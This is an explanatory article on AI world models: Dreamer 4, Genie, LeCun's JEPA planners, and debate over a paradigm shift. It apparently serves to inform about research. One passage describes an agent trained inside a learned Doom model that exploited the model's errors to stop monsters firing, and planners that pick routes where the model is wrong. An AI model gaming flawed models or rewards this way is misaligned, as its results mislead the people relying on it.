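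Dreamer 4's 0.7 per cent amounts to seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, so few that luck could have halved or doubled the number. Its results on an earlier milestone, making an iron pickaxe, are stronger evidence. Dreamer 4 made one in 29 per cent of episodes, compared with 11 per cent for an agent built on Gemma 3, a Google language model that also accepts images. Part of the gap comes from Dreamer 4's extra practice in imagination, since the Gemma agent had only imitated the players. But Hafner and colleagues found that imitation alone worked better when it started from the world model than from Gemma. For this one game, learning to predict video was the better preparation, although Gemma had been trained with far more data and computation.

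The world model needed few recorded actions. When it trained on all the video but only 100 hours of the players' actions, its predictions responded to actions 85 per cent as accurately as with all the actions by one measure, and just as accurately by another. If this holds outside Minecraft, developers could train world models mostly on ordinary web video, which has no record of the controls people pressed.

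### Errors that grow along a rollout

A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each one starts from the one before. Suppose the delivery robot's model misplaces it by 1 cm at each step and also enlarges any error already present by a tenth, perhaps because a robot slightly off course turns at slightly the wrong moment. The error after each step is then

new error = 1.1 × old error + 1 cm

After 10 steps the error is 16 cm. After 50 it is 11.6 metres, and the imagined robot may be in another room. If the surroundings reduced errors, as a narrow corridor guides a robot back to the middle, the multiplier might be 0.9 and the error would never exceed 10 cm.

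LeCun's argument that errors compound also applies to world models, and recovery is less likely because a rollout receives no real observations that could correct a mistake. Agents limit these errors by starting rollouts from real states and keeping them short, as Dreamer does, or by observing and planning again after every real action. Sutton's options would also help by replacing thousands of small predictions with a few large ones, provided the large ones are accurate.

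Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to the frames it has already generated, so that small flaws in them have less effect on the next frame. Its network predicts each clean frame directly, rather than the difference between the frame and random noise. Together with a matching adjustment to the training penalty, this change reduced a standard measure of error in generated video from 124 to 57. A person playing inside the finished world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The best earlier Minecraft model allowed the player to complete only five, and it tended to fill the scene with large structures after the player placed a few blocks.

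### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A model can be accurate on average and still mislead a planner. Suppose the robot compares 100 routes. The model correctly predicts a return of 5 for 99 of them. The last goes down a staircase, which the robot has never encountered, and the model predicts 8 when the true return is −20. Averaged over all routes, the error is only 0.28. But the planner picks the route with the highest predicted return, so it always chooses the stairs.

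Small random errors cause a milder version of the problem, which gets worse as the search gets larger. If every route is really worth 5 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest predicted return will be about 7.5 among 100 routes and about 8.9 among 10,000, but the robot will get 5 in both cases.

A policy that trains inside a model can find such mistakes without explicit search. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs. In some games simulated by the model, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing, but this did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by making its predictions more random.

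Dyna, MuZero and DreamerV3 can correct errors in their world models because the agent tries its plan in the real environment and the model learns from the failure. A physical robot learning this way could fall down the stairs. Dreamer 4 can't correct itself this way, since it trains entirely on recordings. Hafner and colleagues therefore penalise its policy for moving far from what the human players did. They also train the world model's predictions on an unselected sample of play, because a model trained only on successful clips might learn that almost any action leads to success. The penalty also discourages the agent from trying strategies that no player in the recordings used.

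### Generated worlds as training grounds

DreamerV3 learned about one environment at a time, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models generate environments on request. Google DeepMind (2024) said in its Genie 2 announcement that a shortage of rich and varied environments had held back the training of general agents.

Genie 3 produces a world from a text description and generates each frame in response to the user's movements. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported in *Genie 3* that its worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. To test whether the two systems would work together, they placed SIMA, a DeepMind agent for 3D games, in these worlds and gave it goals to reach. Their announcement gives no success rates and does not report that SIMA improved as a result. An agent could perform only a limited range of actions, and the model had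 trouble with interactions between several independent characters.

Later accounts of Genie 3's consistency were more modest. TechSpot reported from a Google talk to game developers that it could keep a world consistent for around a minute. Its successor, Genie 4, was released on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*, it doubles the time limit to two minutes, adds sound, simulates collisions better and lets users change the scene by typing as they explore. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* still recommends Genie 3 for longer sessions, which can now last up to three minutes. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that details drift and objects change abruptly or vanish.

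A world that lasts two minutes is too short for finding a diamond in Minecraft, which takes a person 20 minutes. An agent could practise opening a door in such a world, but not tidying a house, because it would have to remember which rooms it had finished.

Most generated worlds also don't give a program direct access to the state of objects, as conventional simulators do. To reward a robot for putting a cup on a shelf, the training program needs the cup's position. A conventional simulator stores that position as a number, whereas a video model outputs only pixels, so another network has to infer it from the image. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, examined 163 papers that built world models and found only six systems that let a program look up the state of objects or physical properties while running. They attribute many of the models' physical errors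 to the training method, which teaches a model what usually appears in video rather than the physical laws behind it.

### Beyond games and simulators

The best evidence from the physical world comes from small tasks. DayDreamer ran Dreamer on real robots, and a four-legged one learned to stand up and walk in about an hour. But this walking experiment tested the model on only one body and one floor, with a reward that sensors could measure. Wang and colleagues also cite MoDem-V2, in which a real robot learned to handle objects with the help of a world model. Practice inside a world model is especially valuable for robots because real ones are slow and break.

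MuZero has been used outside games at least once. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues that applied it to video compression, where the agent decides how much data to use for each part of a video. The task suits MuZero because a program can compress the same video thousands of times and measure the result exactly.

The larger world models are at an earlier stage. A version of Dreamer 4 trained on recordings of robots let people steer an imagined robot to pick up objects or turn over a bowl, but no real robot acted on its predictions. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest language model, broke a robot's task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, to rehearse the task before a robot attempted it. The same article, relying on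 Wikipedia, says that the self-driving car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator.

Minecraft signals when a player picks up a diamond. A household robot would need a similar signal when the kitchen is clean, and even a model that predicts the kitchen perfectly would not provide one.

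## LeCun's objective-driven architecture and its results

In LeCun's design, a separate part of the agent, the cost module, evaluates whether a task is done, such as whether a kitchen is clean. His 2022 paper describes the design but reports no experiments. Researchers have since built and tested the world model and the search for actions. Most of their tests use a picture of the finished task instead of the cost module.

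### Six modules

The delivery robot can illustrate what each module does.

| Module | Job | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the current task | Makes lifts and door numbers matter, and unsorted letters not |
| Perception | Estimates the present state from the sensors | Works out that the robot is in the post room, facing the ramp |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of actions | Predicts that the wheels will slip on the wet ramp |
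| Cost | Scores how undesirable a state is | Gives a high number to a fall |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Remembers that the lift was out of order five minutes ago |
| Actor | Proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors | Compares the ramp with the lift |

The cost module adds two numbers together:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a set of hard-wired terms that training never changes. LeCun compares them to pain and hunger. TC is the trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs. Suppose a robot is far from its charger with 5 per cent of its battery left. The intrinsic cost of a flat battery is still zero because the robot is running. But its memory holds ten similar occasions, and on eight of them the battery soon went flat, at a cost of 50. A critic trained on those records predicts the average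 cost, 40, so the robot turns back. The critic is close to a value function with its sign reversed.

The configurator can raise or lower the weight of each term, which would let the same robot switch from delivering parcels to cleaning a kitchen. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a large task into smaller ones.

In the fast mode, a policy inside the actor maps perception directly to action. In the deliberate mode, the agent uses model-predictive control, in which the actor proposes a sequence of actions and revises it until the total predicted cost stops falling.

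Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost. The actor can therefore adjust its plan in the direction that reduces the cost, instead of trying changes at random. Deliberation is slow, and LeCun expects an agent to have a single world model that it can apply to only one task at a time. He therefore proposes training the fast policy to reproduce the choices reached by deliberation, much as a learner driver thinks about every turn of the wheel at first but after some months steers mostly without thinking.

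### How a JEPA learns, and how it collapses

The world model in this design is a JEPA, which consists of two encoders and a predictor. One encoder turns the present observation x into a representation, which is a list of numbers. The other does the same for the later observation y, and in many versions it is the same network. The predictor takes the first representation and the action a, and tries to produce the second:

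s_x = encoder(x)

s_y = encoder(y)

energy = ‖predictor(s_x, a) − s_y‖²

The energy is the squared distance between the prediction and the representation of what followed. If the predictor outputs (2, 5) and the later frame's representation is (2, 4), the energy is 1. Training lowers the energy for observations that followed one another. The encoder can also lower it by leaving out details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves.

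The encoder can also take this too far. If it outputs (0, 0) for every image, the predictor only has to output (0, 0), and the energy is always zero. That is the best possible training result, but the representation contains no information about the images. Researchers call this collapse. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse in this way, because its targets are the pixels themselves, which training doesn't change.

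Much of the research on JEPAs since 2022 has aimed to prevent collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes the main remedies. One is to produce the targets with a second encoder that isn't trained directly and whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. This works in practice, but in general it does not minimise any well-defined quantity, so nobody fully understands why it works. Another remedy, used in DINO-WM, is to freeze an encoder already trained on other images so that it cannot collapse, but the world model can then represent only what that encoder captures.

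A third approach adds penalties to the training objective. PLDM, another JEPA for planning, penalises any number in the representation that varies too little from image to image. This penalty alone would let the encoder output 192 copies of one useful number, so PLDM also penalises numbers that vary together. Further terms for changes over time bring the objective to seven parts, which developers have to balance by setting six weights.

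To prevent collapse, LeCun's collaborators now favour a single penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the representations of a large batch of images to form a bell curve in every direction. The training procedure picks a random direction, meaning a random weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, and calculates that sum for every image in the batch. It then tests how far the sums depart from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, repeats this for 1,024 random directions in total, and averages the results. A collapsed encoder gives the same sum for every image, so the sums form a spike instead of a bell curve and the penalty is large. A mathematical theorem guarantees that if the sums match this bell curve in all directions, the whole distribution of representations is a multidimensional bell curve.

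### Planning towards a picture of the goal

To use a trained JEPA, a person shows the agent an image of the desired result. The encoder turns the present image and the goal image into representations, and the agent searches for

the actions a₁, …, a_H that minimise ‖ŝ_H − s_goal‖²

where ŝ_H is the state that the predictor expects after H steps. The agent chooses the plan whose predicted end lies nearest the goal.

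For example, suppose an agent on a line starts at 0, its goal is at 3, and it can move forward by 1 or 2 at each of two steps. The representation here is the position itself, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Plan | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | (2 − 3)² = 1 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | (3 − 3)² = 0 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | (3 − 3)² = 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | (4 − 3)² = 1 |

Two plans reach the goal, and the rule scores them equally because it measures only the final position. If there were a puddle at position 2, an intrinsic cost for getting wet would favour (1, 2), which skips that position. Planners that use only the distance to a goal image have no such cost. They also have no critic and no configurator, so their results are evidence about the world model and the search, but provide little evidence about whether LeCun's cost module would work.

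Because a robot arm has too many possible plans to list, LeWorldModel, built by Maes and colleagues, samples 300 random action sequences and predicts where each would end. It keeps the 30 that end nearest the goal, then samples 300 more that resemble them. On one task it runs up to 30 rounds of this, so making a single plan can require predicting the outcomes of 9,000 action sequences.

### From web video to a robot arm

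Assran, Bardes and other former colleagues of LeCun's at Meta ran the first prominent test on real robots, described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the representation of the missing parts, using the moving-average remedy against collapse. Then they froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including the commands that moved it.

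The researchers tested the model on Franka robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. These figures come from 20 trials per object. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a planner that used Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generation model.

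This is good evidence that a JEPA can learn from ordinary video and then guide a real machine with little robot data. But each task was short, and people had already broken it into stages. The arm received three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and had 4, 10 and 4 actions respectively to reach them. Assran, Bardes and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

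### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, has 15 million weights in total, compared with about a billion in V-JEPA 2's encoder alone, and trains on a single chip in a few hours. Maes and colleagues trained its encoder and predictor together from raw images, using only two loss terms, the prediction error and SIGReg. The training data were recordings of images and actions, with no rewards.

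The main test of LeWorldModel was Push-T, a simulated task in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. Each starting position came from a recording, the goal was the position 25 steps later in the same recording, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts, DINO-WM in 92 and PLDM in 78. The test had only 50 starting positions, so the lead over DINO-WM amounts to two more successes, averaged over three training runs. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a simulated arm, and both DINO-WM and PLDM did better at Two-Room, where a dot has to find its way through a door.

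LeWorldModel's clearest advantage over DINO-WM is speed. It used about 200 times fewer tokens per image and planned up to 48 times faster, in under a second. Its lead over PLDM depends on how the agent searches for plans. When Maes and colleagues replaced random sampling with a common gradient-based method, LeWorldModel scored 84 per cent and PLDM 80.

One experiment with LeWorldModel bears on LeCun's objection to predicting pixels. When LeWorldModel was also trained to reconstruct the image, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96 to 86 per cent. DreamerV3 had benefited a great deal from reconstruction, so the value of reconstruction seems to depend on what else the network learns from. SIGReg may partly replace reconstruction, since both force the representation to keep differences between images.

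The representation still lacks some information that a planner would need. Maes and colleagues tested whether a separate small network could read physical facts from it. In the cube task, the network could recover the cube's position almost perfectly but had little success with its orientation, which an agent must know to plan to turn the cube. The results for the other two systems were much the same.

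### Planning at several timescales

Twenty-five steps is a short task, and Maes and colleagues list the short planning horizon as a limitation. In their 2026 paper *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues stack several JEPAs to plan further ahead, an idea from LeCun's 2022 paper. The first level predicts five environment steps at a time, the second ten and the third twenty. Each level takes the representation below it as input and learns its own.

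Planning starts at the third and highest level, which in a maze searches for a few large moves that would bring the agent to the goal. The first state in its plan becomes a target for the second level. The first state in the second level's plan becomes a target for the first level, which chooses the motor commands. This resembles planning with Sutton's options, except that each large step always lasts the same time, whereas an option ends when its termination condition is met.

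Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated environments, with 50 tasks in each and three training runs. The flat planner in the table below uses LeWorldModel's design but a different search method.

| Environment | Steps to the goal | Steps allowed | Flat (%) | Two levels (%) | Three levels (%) | Four levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms with a moving distraction | 75 | 210 | 40.7 | 81.3 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
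| Four-legged robot in a maze | about 82 | 350 | 18.0 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| Arm moving a cube | 20 | 30 | 32.0 | 47.3 | 60.0 | 55.3 |
| Push-T | 75 | 90 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 17.3 | 0.7 |

The flat planner scored 40 per cent on Push-T, far below the 96 per cent in the LeWorldModel paper. The search method explains part of the difference, but the flat planner's goals were also three times further away, and scores for these systems mean little without the distance to the goal.

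A second level helped in every environment and a third in all but Push-T. Zhang and colleagues think the Push-T recordings were too short. Each training example takes 61 consecutive steps for a three-level model and 121 for a four-level model, and the recordings average 125. The four-level model therefore had only 14 per cent as many examples as the flat one. If that explanation is right, deeper hierarchies will need long recordings, which are harder to collect on real robots.

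In the maze, the higher levels retained the robot's position but not the exact pose of its legs. The legs swing back and forth many times while the robot crosses a room, so their pose is hard to predict 20 steps ahead. LeCun had predicted that abstraction would emerge in this way, but it did so only where some variables changed much faster than others. In Push-T and the cube task, where the fastest variables changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, the higher levels discarded little.

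Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of abstraction from that of larger steps. They compared H-JEPA with HWM, an earlier hierarchical planner that uses one representation for all its levels. Three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM in the maze, but the two did about equally well in the four rooms and Push-T. The researchers also tested the flat search with the distance to the goal measured in a higher level's representation. This raised success in the maze from 18 per cent to between 21 and 31 per cent, depending on the model. Most of the rise to 73 per cent therefore required planning at the higher levels as well as measuring distance there.

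### A second kind of collapse

H-JEPA's results on real-world video revealed a problem that SIGReg can't detect. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on DROID, a large collection of recordings of people remotely operating robot arms, in which the room, lighting and objects vary between recordings. Without an additional fix, the model was useless for planning.

An extreme case shows the cause. Suppose the encoder gives each kitchen its own number, drawn from a bell curve, and repeats that number for every frame filmed there. The number for the next frame is perfectly predictable because the kitchen doesn't change. Across all the recordings, the numbers form a bell curve, so they also satisfy SIGReg. But the representation only identifies the kitchen and contains nothing about the robot's arm.

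The remedy was to add a third part to the training. Another network must infer, from the representations of two successive moments, which action came between them, which is impossible unless the representations include the arm. With this addition, the flat model planned well, and a second level improved it further. The method needs a record of the actions, so it does not by itself solve the problem for ordinary web video.

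Zhang and colleagues had the model plan 36 steps, or about seven seconds, and compared the arm's planned path with the path a human operator had taken in 16 recordings. They did not run the plans on a robot, and an arm can follow the operator's path closely and still drop the cup, so the results do not measure how often the plans would succeed.

### When the representation matches the world

These failures raise the question of when a JEPA can be relied on to represent the right things. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a theorem about this question for LeJEPA, the simplest member of the family. LeJEPA has no predictor, and its training only brings the representations of successive moments close together while SIGReg keeps the representations distributed in a bell curve.

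The theorem assumes that a set of hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, produces the images. The variables must be independent of one another, their overall statistics must stay the same over time, and each must follow a bell curve. From one moment to the next, each variable changes as

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value survives and η is fresh random noise. Under these conditions, the best possible LeJEPA representation is the true set of variables, apart from a rotation or reflection. It doesn't matter how complicated the process is that turns the variables into images, provided that the images don't lose any of the information.

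The proof relies on the fact that distorting a variable lowers its correlation from one moment to the next. With ρ = 0.9, a feature proportional to a joint's angle has a correlation of 0.9 between moments. The correlation is 0.9², or 0.81, for the component of a feature that varies with the square of the angle, and 0.73 for the cube. Training favors features that change little between moments, so every distortion worsens the score and the undistorted variables score best.

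Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that meet the other conditions, the bell curve is the only distribution for which this works. With any other distribution, the most stable feature is a stretched version of the variable that keeps its values in order but spaces them unevenly.

A rotation doesn't hurt a planner that looks for the state nearest the goal. If one joint is 3 units from its goal and the other is 4, the distance is 5. After a rotation the differences might be 5 and 0, but the distance is still 5. Klindt and colleagues prove that the planner would choose the same actions as one that knew the true variables, if the cost doesn't change under rotation.

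A rotation would change many of the costs in LeCun's design, however. A cost for overheating depends only on the temperature, which a rotation may spread across every number in the representation. Someone would then have to use examples with known temperatures to find the combination of numbers that gives the temperature. For a similar reason, *DSReg* (2026) calls recovery up to a rotation the weaker notion, and aims to recover each variable separately.

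The conditions are also demanding, since the variables must be independent and follow bell curves. A door is either open or closed, so its state doesn't follow a bell curve, and a cup on a tray moves when the tray does, so their positions aren't independent. Klindt and colleagues argue that the variables that matter for a task often combine many small influences, which tends to produce bell curves, though they describe this as an argument and not as evidence. They also prove that small departures from perfect training cause only small errors, but that result still assumes bell-curve variables.

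### Why goal-directed data caused trouble

To test the theorem on images, Klindt and colleagues used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They measured recovery with R², which is 1 when a linear formula connects the representation and the true angles perfectly, and 0 when the formula does no better than guessing the average. R² reached 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from a bell curve, as the theorem requires, but never rose above 0.5 when they used 10,000 recordings of an arm that had learned to reach for targets.

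An arm that reaches for targets spends most of its time in a few useful poses, so its angles don't form a bell curve. But other conditions also failed in the same recordings, because the two joints changed at different speeds and the angles wrapped round at their limits. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the fall came from pursuing goals.

The figure of 0.5 also overstates the loss of information, because it measures how well the true angles predict the representation. In the other direction, the representation predicted the two angles with R² of 0.80 and 0.78 at the best setting. The encoder had kept most of the information about the joints but had mixed it with other information or distorted it. Distortion matters for planning because the shortest path in the representation is then a detour for the arm, and Klindt and colleagues found that such plans did take longer routes.

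A model can still plan usefully without meeting the theorem's conditions. LeWorldModel was trained on goal-directed recordings of Reacher, yet it outperformed PLDM and DINO-WM on that task over 25 steps.

Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through something close to a random walk. H-JEPA's maze results partly support this advice. When Zhang and colleagues trained the lower level on random exploration and the upper level on purposeful journeys, the robot succeeded in 67 per cent of tasks. Swapping the two kinds of data reduced its success rate to 2 per cent. Random movement seems to teach an agent how its body works but not how to cross a building. It would also be a slow way to learn kitchen tasks such as washing a plate, because a robot would rarely perform them by chance.

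### Small changes that break the models

In the same month, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) released *stable-worldmodel*, a benchmark and shared platform for training and comparing world models. They built it partly because researchers kept writing their own versions of the same tools. At least five recent papers had separately programmed the same search method, so differences in their scores might come from the code. They also used the platform to test what happens when the colours, shapes and physics of a task change after training.

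Tech Times reports that one model succeeded in about 50.8 per cent of attempts at Push-T in the original scene. Changing the colour of the dot that does the pushing cut this to about 12 per cent, and changing the background colour cut it to about 6 per cent. Adding distracting squares sharply lowered the success rate of every model tested.

The score of 50.8 per cent is much lower than LeWorldModel's 96 per cent on a task with the same name. The benchmark can draw starting points and goals either at random or from recordings, and random goals may be harder to reach.

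The effect of the background is a problem for LeCun's argument, since a JEPA is supposed to leave out irrelevant detail. It probably arose because the background never changed during training. The encoder was never trained to give the same representation for a green background as for a white one, so its output for a new colour could be almost anything. More varied training data might fix this, but the variety in DROID led H-JEPA to represent the room and ignore the arm.

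According to Tech Times, prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed in an altered scene, because the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

### AMI Labs

LeCun founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) after leaving Meta in November 2025. Tech Times reports that the Paris company raised $1.03bn in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5bn before the new money. Its investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Bezos Expeditions. The article calls this the largest seed round by a European start-up, a record that Silver's company broke a month later.

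Chief executive Alexandre LeBrun said at the time of the funding that the company would need about a year to produce something usable in real products, and that it would start with healthcare, robotics and industrial automation. Cameras and sensors in factories and hospitals produce a lot of data that nobody has described in words, so a model that learns from observation would be useful there. A factory also changes less from day to day than the rooms in DROID, which would suit models that fail when the background changes.

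H-JEPA is part of AMI's research, since all five of its authors list the company among their affiliations. They have published their code and name controlling a physical robot as the next step. LeBrun's year ends in March 2027.

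## Whether these proposals break with the current paradigm

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton announced a "paradigm shift" in AI. That same month, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, on the assumption that the current paradigm would continue. Silver still worked at Google DeepMind, and he and Sutton thank Rohin Shah, the plan's first author, for comments on their essay. Both documents can be right because they use "paradigm" in different senses.

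### Four meanings of the phrase

The narrowest meaning of "current paradigm" is a transformer that learns to predict text. Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all language models, and they process each token using what they have computed for earlier ones. In his 2024 slides, LeCun describes language models as transformers with 1 billion to 500 billion weights that output one token at a time, and his criticism of "current AI technology" is mostly about these models. This definition leaves out preference training, which chatbots already went through in 2022.

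*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, includes the stages after pretraining in the current paradigm. In its account, developers pretrain a large transformer on human-made data, fine-tune it in several stages, often with reinforcement learning, and then freeze its weights. The finished model may still reason at length, look things up and use tools.

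They separate evolutions of this paradigm from shifts away from it. An evolution is something many researchers are already trying to add to frontier models, such as a much longer memory or continual learning. A shift is a more drastic change, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure, and their possible examples include pretraining by reinforcement learning and explicit world models. They don't apply the distinction consistently, because they later list robust internal world models among the evolutions, citing MuZero and an early version of Dreamer.

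Shah and colleagues' definition is far broader. It covers any approach that scales up computation and data, uses them for learning and search, and looks for algorithms that use them more efficiently. The plan concentrates on models that learn by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the training penalty. As examples of the paradigm's success, Shah and colleagues give language models and AlphaGo, which Silver helped build. They also cite a review of deep learning that LeCun co-wrote and Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. By this definition, then, all three men who want to replace today's AI helped found the paradigm. A system would break with it only by doing very little learning, like the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, or by running a copy of a human brain.

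The "current paradigm continuation assumption" is that systems that learn and search will remain the dominant way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. Its proponents argue that computation, data and algorithms have driven most progress so far and can plausibly keep growing until about 2030, and that any rival would start far behind in money, trained staff and results. They also give a reason for doubt, which is that the cost of training a frontier system grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate it would rise about 80-fold in five years, which would make a cheaper method very attractive. The more than $2bn that investors have since put into Silver's and LeCun's companies doesn't count against the assumption, because both companies are building systems that learn and search.

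A fourth way to draw the line is by where a system's goals come from. Whatever goals a language model has come from training. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* why this is also largely true of agents with a hand-written reward function. Such an agent generally compares complex plans using a learned value function, which the reward function corrects only after the agent has acted. Byrnes doesn't offer this as a definition of the paradigm, but it is a trait that language models and reinforcement-learning agents share. LeCun claims to have avoided it, promising in his slides systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

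### Four systems side by side

The table compares the two proposals with two kinds of system that developers have built. The human prior is a language model's tendency, learned in pretraining, to think and behave in human-like ways.

| System | Source of training signal | Human prior | Weight changes in use | Method of choosing actions | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 2022 | Human text, then human ratings | Strong | None | Policy, one token at a time | Transformer |
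| Language-model agent, 2026 | Human text, human ratings and many verifiable rewards | Strong, though reinforcement learning may weaken it | Usually none, but it can keep notes | Policy, usually after written reasoning | Transformer with tools |
| Silver and Sutton's agent | Mostly its own experience, with grounded rewards | Weak, or absent without pretraining | Continual, though adapting in context also counts as learning | Policy and value function, with planning in a learned world model | Left open |
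| LeCun's planner | Prediction of sensory data, with hard-wired costs | Weak, since it learns to predict people and not to act like them | Corrections to the world model or critic when a plan fails | Search for the lowest predicted cost | JEPA world model and five other modules |

Both proposals break with the current paradigm if that means text prediction with transformers. But the leading agents of 2026 also partly depart from it, because much of their training rewards them for passing tests. This definition is therefore a poor standard for judging their successors.

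Whether Silver and Sutton's proposal is a paradigm shift under Genewein and colleagues' definition depends on which agent they build. Silver's company plans to use no pretraining, which would be a shift. Javed would accept an agent that starts from a pretrained network and keeps learning after release, but that looks more like an evolution of the current paradigm. LeCun's planner would be a shift because it has an explicit world model and a new architecture.

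Neither proposal breaks with the paradigm as Shah and colleagues describe it. Both rely on large neural networks that learn from a lot of data, and both use search. Even Sutton's remedy for loss of plasticity, which restarts a few units at random during training, would count as another algorithmic improvement.

If the test is where the goals come from, only LeCun's design breaks with the current paradigm, and only partly. People write its intrinsic costs, but its critic is trained, and even a hard-wired cost for overheating depends on a temperature value taken from a representation that the network learned. The JEPA planners that researchers have tested can't resolve this question because they have no intrinsic costs.

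None of the four definitions directly measures the human prior, although many of today's safety methods depend on it. A developer could keep using transformers with frozen weights while spending a larger share of training on reinforcement learning each year. The models might then gradually become less human-like, without a clear year in which the paradigm changed.

### A gradual transition or a return to MuZero

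Silver and Sutton describe the change as partly gradual. They believe today's technology is already a powerful enough foundation for it, and they say the transition may have begun in language models. Their chart of AI's successive paradigms plots the share of the field's effort and computation that goes into reinforcement learning. If paradigms are defined by that share, a field can move from one to the next without replacing its networks.

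Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the training stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much computation as pretraining itself, or more. These stages often consist of reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, but they also include training on carefully chosen data, so reinforcement learning alone must use less computation than the stages combined.

Byrnes thinks that the agents in Silver and Sutton's essay have more in common with MuZero than with language models, mainly because pretraining turns what a language model observes directly into what it does. If the next letter in a text is "a", pretraining makes the network more likely to write "a" in the same context. A robot that watches a person climb the stairs can't learn to climb them in the same way. It can learn to predict what the person will look like on the next step, but that prediction contains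 no commands for its own motors.

Byrnes argues that people imitate one another because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding after seeing someone she admires do it, or be put off it if she despises the person. A pretrained network has no wants at that stage, so it continues people's text without having any reason to admire them. An agent that learned only from its own rewards would therefore pick up human habits only where they helped it.

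AlphaProof, the main example in Silver and Sutton's essay, doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it searches much as MuZero does but began as a language model. DeepSeek-R1, the other system the essay relies on for evidence, is plainly a language model. Byrnes's comparison fits these two systems less well than it fits Sutton's OaK and the agents that Silver's company says it will build.

Byrnes also assumed in 2025 that nearly all of a language model's ability came from pretraining, though he granted that reinforcement learning contributed a small and rising share. The change in how developers use their computation makes that assumption less safe but doesn't refute it, because Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can use a lot of computation mainly to make existing skills more reliable.

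Silver and Sutton's claim that today's technology suffices also depends on "appropriately chosen algorithms". These include better exploration methods and new kinds of world model, which they say language models had needed less because they could rely on human data. Sutton's partner Javed has since said that developers can't add his and Sutton's method for continual learning to an existing model. The essay's gradual account is therefore a fairly good description of what the large laboratories are doing, while Byrnes's comparison is closer to what Silver and Sutton still have to build.

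### Where the two proposals conflict

LeCun would keep reinforcement learning only as a fallback, to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. Silver and Sutton would have an agent learn nearly everything through reinforcement learning.

LeCun complains that reinforcement learning needs "insane amounts of trials". Suppose a robot takes 300 steps and then falls down the stairs. The fall gives it one bad reward, which doesn't identify the step that caused it. On the same trip, a world model that represents each moment with 192 numbers, as LeWorldModel does, can compare 57,600 predicted numbers with the actual ones. Many of those numbers will be redundant, but the robot can still learn much more about how stairs work from them than from the single reward.

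This is a good argument for learning a world model but a weaker one against reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton's agents would also learn from their observations, and Dreamer already combines a learned world model with reinforcement learning. The critic module in LeCun's proposed architecture is also close to a value function.

The proposals disagree more sharply over who may change the objective. The safety terms in LeCun's cost function are meant to be immutable, whereas Silver and Sutton want a reward function that changes in response to the user. For example, a delivery robot that keeps two metres away from people would be useless in a narrow corridor. Silver and Sutton's robot could learn from complaints to keep only one metre away. LeCun's robot would stay two metres away until an engineer rewrote the rule, but complaints also couldn't reduce the distance to as little as ten centimetres.

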